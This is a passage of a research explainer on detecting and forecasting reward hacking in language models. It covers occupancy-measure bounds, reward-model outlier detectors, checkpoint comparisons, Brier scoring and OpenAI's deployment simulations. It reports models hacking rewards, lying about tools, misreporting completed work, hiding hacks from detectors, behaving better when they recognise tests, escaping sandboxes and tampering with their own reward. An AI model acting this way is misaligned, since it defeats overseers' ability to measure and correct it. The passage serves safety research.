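They also recommend a different distance, the $\chi^2$ divergence, which reacts much more strongly to behavior that was rare under the trusted policy. If $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the new and trusted policies, it is

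$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1.$$

In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, an output's probability rose from one in a trillion to one in 1,000, and KL barely changed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for that change is only about 0.0003, but $\chi^2$ is about a million. A developer would still need enough rollouts to see the new output at least once.

With this distance, a developer can sometimes establish that a new policy is better than the trusted one. Let $\Delta R$ and $\Delta R^*$ be the changes in average proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

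$$\Delta R^* \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, a $\chi^2$ of 2 guarantees that true reward has risen by at least 0.19, which rules out reward hacking. A $\chi^2$ of 4 gives a lower limit of −0.25, so true reward may have fallen, but the formula can't establish that the policy hacks. The developer has to measure true reward only for the trusted policy, which is a practical advantage. But if the new policy does anything that the trusted one never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

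### Distances inside a reward model

For chatbots, researchers have tried to solve the problem of honest improvement by measuring distance in a space that mostly reflects quality. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to compress each response into a representation that keeps only the information useful for predicting human preferences. After reinforcement learning, most hacked responses lay far from the original model's responses in this space.

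The Cluster Separation Index detector groups the new responses into clusters. For each cluster, it multiplies the number of responses by the distance from the cluster's center to the nearest original response. It then adds up the results for all clusters. For example, a cluster of 90 responses at a distance of 0.2 and a cluster of 10 at a distance of 5 give 18 + 50 = 68, so a small group of outliers can account for most of the index.

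In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outlying responses appeared, and stayed high. It therefore identified hacking that had already begun, although Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes it as an early indicator. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring has some delay.

A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the original responses vary in each direction. A shift of 0.5 is ordinary in a direction where their standard deviation is 1, but extreme where it is 0.1. The new detector flags a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the original responses. In four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of flagged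 responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. This method also detects hacking when it starts instead of predicting it.

Encouragingly, ordinary improved responses stayed close to the original ones. But GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked using a list of familiar faults, such as excessive caution, repetition and failure to answer the question. A subtler exploit might not stand out. The method also depends on the special reward model, because outliers in a standard one didn't reliably correspond to hacks. It can't be applied directly to coding tasks scored by automatic tests, because they have no reward model to examine.

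Some detectors examine the score itself. Wang and colleagues describe a stress test that changes either the formatting or the content of a policy's outputs during training and compares the effects on the evaluator's score. It can flag a checkpoint whose gains come from presentation alone, but only after those gains have appeared. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also includes an anomaly detector for sudden jumps and other unusual patterns in rewards. Its alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of the anomaly scores in its training data. If those data contain no hacking, about one in ten normal cases will trigger a false alarm.

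### Comparing checkpoints

A developer can also compare how training changes a model's parameters at different times. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from SimHack's, did this in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with a loophole. At steps 20 and 80, they subtracted the starting parameters from the current ones and found the main direction of the change in each part of the network. They then measured how closely the two directions matched, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

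The average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.6 in a hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. The proxy reward had already leveled off near 0.9 by about step 50, so this difference is not an advance warning. Comparing steps 20 and 30 might give one, but Deng, Huang and colleagues don't report that test. They present the work as preliminary, and estimating the false alarm rate would take many more clean runs. A model that switches to a better honest method might also change direction.

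The size of the gradient might give early warning of a change in behavior. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that the gradient's size peaked well before a model's behavior changed. But they studied changes in alignment during fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning on a hackable score. A developer also couldn't tell from the peak whether the coming change was good or bad.

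Comparing a finished model with its version from before reinforcement learning can reveal more about what changed, but it comes too late to give a warning. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to pick out the finished model's response from a set that otherwise came from the earlier version. The network learns which features have become more common, and so what training appears to have rewarded. The researchers then looked for features that were unusually strong in known hacks. These features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the proxy reward alone. The method needs examples of a hack, so it may miss hacks that nobody has noticed.

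### Training against the detector

Pan and colleagues suggested adding a working detector's score to the training objective, but warned that the policy would then be optimized against the detector. In the earlier COVID example, a policy penalized for its mean distance from the trusted policy could copy that policy exactly on the 195 ordinary days. Its mean distance would fall from 0.025 to 0.015 while it continued to hack on the other five. Baker and colleagues' agent similarly kept hacking but hid its intent.

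Using a detector as a penalty can still reduce hacking. When Miao, Ding and colleagues penalized the Mahalanobis distance during training, GPT-4 generally preferred the resulting responses to those from training without the penalty. The share of outliers also stayed low, but this isn't independent evidence, because training had directly reduced the distance used to identify outliers. Deng, Huang and colleagues restricted parameter updates to directions learned from a short period of training on clean data. After two passes through the problems, true reward was above 0.5, compared with 0 for ordinary training. This restriction would be expected to keep update directions stable whether or not the model hacked, so a developer who uses either method needs a separate check for hacking.

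*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a detector against a policy that searches for exploits. The detector examines the reward model's internal representations and learns from examples of hacks, which are responses that earn more proxy reward than the preferred answer but differ from it in ways that don't match human preferences. This may make the detector harder to fool, but its training covers only exploits that the opposing policy can find, and a stronger policy may find others.

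## Checking a forecast before relying on it

A forecasting method that worked in one experiment may fail on the next model. Before relying on it, a developer can test it on an existing model by forecasting that model's behavior using only weaker models, then comparing the forecast with what the model did.

### Testing a method on a model that already exists

In a retrospective test, the forecaster picks a strong model and sets aside all existing measurements of it. They fit the method to weaker models and write down the forecast, along with the tasks, detector and threshold they will use to judge whether it came true. They look at the strong model's results only after this.

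Someone testing a forecasting method on past results can easily cheat by accident, for example by choosing a formula after seeing the full curves, as Gao and colleagues did for reinforcement learning. The list of exploits can also reveal the answer. A test run today on models from 2025 will naturally include exploits that became known that year, but a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had that list.

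The forecast also has to beat simpler methods. One baseline is to predict that the next model will hack as often as the last one. Another is to extend a straight line through earlier models, although this did even worse than predicting no change in the 2026 reversal on SWE-Bench Pro. For forecasts of onset, the baseline can be a few real runs of the target, at reduced size if necessary. SimHack predicted the typical onset better than five real runs did, but it was barely better at predicting the earliest onsets.

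To compare a forecast with its baselines, the forecaster needs a scoring rule. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, works for yes-or-no questions such as "Will this exploit appear in more than 1% of the strong model's rollouts?" If $f_i$ is the forecast probability for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score over $n$ questions is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

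Lower is better. Here is an invented example with four exploits, none of which the weak models used.

| Exploit | Forecast | No-change baseline | Did it pass 1%? | Forecast's squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.9025 |
| B | 30% | 5% | No | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| C | 10% | 5% | No | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| D | 10% | 5% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.9025 |
| Average | | | | 0.24 | 0.45 |

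The forecast easily beats a prediction of no change, but answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Most of the forecast's error comes from exploit D, where the forecaster was confident and wrong.

The Brier score works poorly for very small probabilities. If a hack doesn't happen, forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million both score almost 0, and if it does happen, both score almost 1. For rare hacks, the forecaster can instead forecast whether the rate will exceed a threshold, as in the table, or use a logarithmic score, which penalizes the one-in-a-million forecast much more heavily when the hack happens.

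### A forecast built from real conversations

The best recent test of this kind is in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. AI graders then counted how often the responses contained misbehavior. In December 2025, three of the researchers had published a post on evaluations built from production traffic.

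They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior in use, and did the same retrospectively for earlier releases. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before its release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts the day before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
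|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is the clearest case of reward hacking on the list. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing a simulated deployment would have revealed it before release. That is encouraging, but it is one fairly common behavior that they already knew about when they ran the audit. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas predicting no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

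The simulation didn't beat the no-change baseline overall. It had a lower logarithmic loss in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly higher average loss. That average depends heavily on a few common behaviors, and excluding fabricated facts would have given the simulation the lower average. The simulation had also been ahead until the researchers noticed that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which suggests that forecasters should check the baseline as carefully as the forecast.

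The simulation did better where behavior changed most. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was more accurate than a forecast of no change. Developers most want to know about these categories, but nobody can identify them in advance.

It also predicted the direction of large changes well. For disallowed content, such as hateful or violent material, it was right in 12 of 13 cases across three releases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in seven of those cases.

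Most of the largest errors seem to have come from the test setup. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, so that the users' requests were the same in both. The large errors remained. They estimate that a perfect copy of the production environment would have left no error above a factor of about 2.5. Their tests had sampled responses with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

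Misbehavior rates also change while a model is in use. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI updates a deployed model's instructions. A forecast that matches the rate in one two-week period may therefore look wrong in another.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and servers that change. For coding work by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the agent's commands. When that model could consult the original session, the code and past results, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without access to them. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, though a stronger model might notice differences that this judge missed.

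Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can make forecasts from public conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat result is better than one might expect, given that its conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

All of these simulations predict how a finished model will behave in use, so they can't be run for a model that hasn't been trained yet. The study's only forecast based solely on a weaker model predicted no change from that model, and it did about as well on average as the simulations.

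### Three model generations are not much evidence

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, but these came from four deployments and covered only three transitions between models. A large number of rollouts gives a precise estimate of each model's hack rate, but it doesn't show how much the method's errors vary from one model to the next.

If a method is no better than its baseline, and each has an even chance of winning on any new generation, the method will still win three times in a row 12.5% of the time. The chance of an unbroken run of wins doesn't fall below 5% until the fifth win.

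Testing many exploits on each model helps less than it seems to, because one mistake in the setup can affect many of them at once. If a forecaster tests $k$ exploits on each of $G$ generations, and errors within a generation have correlation $\rho$, the results are worth about

$$\frac{Gk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three generations, 20 categories and an invented correlation of 0.3, the 60 results are worth about nine. With 1,000 categories they would still be worth only about ten.

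More model generations would help, and small models take the least compute to produce. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs include far more independent training runs than any company's release history. But they used tiny models and two loopholes, so passing there doesn't show that a method works on a frontier model.

### When the model recognizes the test

A strong model may behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. This evaluation awareness biases a forecast, and the bias could grow with ability. Let $h$ be the hack rate in real use, $a$ the share of test rollouts in which the model recognizes the test, and $s$ the share of its hacks that it then holds back. The measured hack rate is

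$$h_{\text{test}} = h\,(1 - a s).$$

In an invented example, a weak model hacks in 4% of real rollouts. It recognizes 20% of tests as tests and hacks half as often in those, so its measured rate is 3.6%, close to the real one. A stronger model hacks in 8% of real rollouts, but it recognizes 90% of tests and hacks 80% less often in those. Its measured rate is 2.2%, so hacking appears to fall even though the real rate has doubled.

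Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. They asked separate copies of the model whether a session was a test, and searched the original reasoning for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the session will be overseen or graded.

| Source of the session | Identified as a test when asked | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
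| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 29% |

These large differences are a good reason to build tests from real use, but they don't give a value for $s$. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation in only 1.2% of samples. A developer could estimate $s$ by planting the same exploit in an obvious test and in a realistic task, then comparing the hack rates.

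There is less evidence that awareness grows with ability. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, more capable models appear more aware of their situation, and awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. But the table covers only one model. In ordinary ChatGPT use, explicit evaluation awareness fell from 10.3 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. Such reasoning is usually mistaken there, so the fall might mean that GPT-5.4 is better at telling tests from real use.

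Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. When Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, their instructions had told them the environment was simulated. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing the environment was simulated. In such cases $s$ is negative, and the test overstates the hack rate in real use.

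A wider review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), also found that tests are a weak guide to real use. It rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and gave none a high rating for how well its findings would carry over to deployment. It rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behavior.

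### What developers do with the evidence

Developers mostly describe measuring models that already exist. Anthropic compared hack rates in the finished Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 models, and it rolled back Mythos Preview's training after a measurement partway through the run. It didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training.

Anthropic has also run an experiment that comes closer to a forecast. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable, to see what would happen without its quality control. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that training on hackable environments can cause much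 worse behavior than cheating on tests. It is weaker evidence that the public models are safe, because another model simulated all the tool calls and the public models may have noticed that they were simulated.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model built to work for long periods behaved in ways its pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. Earlier models gave up when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying, and in one case spent an hour finding a way around them. On another task, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated submissions. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. After its own incidents, Anthropic similarly added a hacking challenge with no permitted solution. Tests like these should catch a repeat of the same behavior, but they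 are based on failures that have already happened.

More recent documents would give forecasts a formal role. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include cleaning training data, penalizing attempts to exploit the environment, and tracking whether models recognize tests, with thresholds that block further progress. By November 2026, OpenAI had described in *Managing frontier AI risk* a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release.

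A forecast would be most useful at a review before the next part of a training run, when the developer can still change the run. Whether to change it depends on what the model will do several hundred steps later, and measurements of the current checkpoint only show what it does now.

### An invented forecast from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans 600 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with 1,000 rollouts per step. A reviewer finds a flaw in the tests that a program could exploit. The weaker system is the model before the run. The numbers in this example are invented.

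The developer first samples 3,000 ordinary rollouts and finds no hacks. By the rule of three, the starting hack rate for this model on these tasks is probably below 0.1%. At 0.1%, training would still sample about one hack per step, so the clean result doesn't justify starting the run.

Next, the developer describes the flaw to the model and tells the model to exploit it. The model succeeds in 60 of 200 trials (30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%). It can already carry out the exploit, so the clean test must mean that it seldom thinks of the exploit or seldom chooses to use it. Training could change both. The 30% isn't a forecast of the hack rate, because the developer gave the model the idea and told it to act on it.

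Finally, the developer simulates the run with a simulator fitted to smaller models. The simulator requires a starting hack rate, and the clean test gives only an upper limit, so the developer tries two values. With a starting rate of 0.1%, hacking reaches half of all rollouts in 90 of 100 simulations, and in the middle 80% of those, onset falls between steps 180 and 420. At 0.001%, it reaches that level in 40 of 100, never before step 350. Giving the two values equal weight, the developer forecasts a 65% chance that hacking will reach half of all rollouts if nobody fixes the flaw.

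The developer first decides to repair the environment. This makes sense even if the simulation is badly wrong, because the exploit already worked in the hinted trials. The developer then repeats those trials. No successes in 200 would put the remaining success rate below about 1.5%.

If a full repair isn't possible, the developer could stop the run at step 150, before nearly all of the simulated onsets, but the model would miss whatever it would have learned later. Or they could keep the full length and add checkpoints to test for hacking. Prime Intellect's planted word took over in about 20 steps, so a check every 100 steps could miss the whole rise. If the developer checks 300 rollouts every 10 steps, each check has a 95% chance of catching at least one hack when the hack rate is 1%.

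The developer should also write down in advance what would count as a miss.

| Evidence | What it supports | What follows | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hacks in 3,000 samples | Starting hack rate below about 0.1% | Use 0.1% as the upper starting value in the simulation | Eight or more hacks in 3,000 new samples from the same model and tasks |
| Success in 30% of hinted trials | The model can already carry out the exploit | Repair the environment | Instructed attempts almost always fail in the real training environment |
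| Simulated onset between steps 180 and 420 | Hacking could take over well before the run ends | Shorten the run or add checkpoints | Onset before step 180 |

One early onset wouldn't prove the simulator wrong, since 9 of the 100 simulations that started from 0.1% had one. Two early onsets in two runs would be much stronger evidence against it, since the chance of that would be less than 1% if the simulator were right.

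If the developer repairs the flaw and hacking never takes over, that outcome doesn't show whether the 65% forecast was right, because the forecast applied only if the flaw stayed. To score it, the developer could train a small copy of the model with the flaw left in, though Anthropic's experiment suggests that the copy should be kept well isolated.

The developer needs a separate forecast for the repaired run, such as a 5% chance that any exploit will reach 10% of rollouts by step 600. If the model finds a different flaw and uses it in 40% of rollouts by then, the forecast has failed, with a Brier score of 0.90, even if the developer was right about the known exploit.
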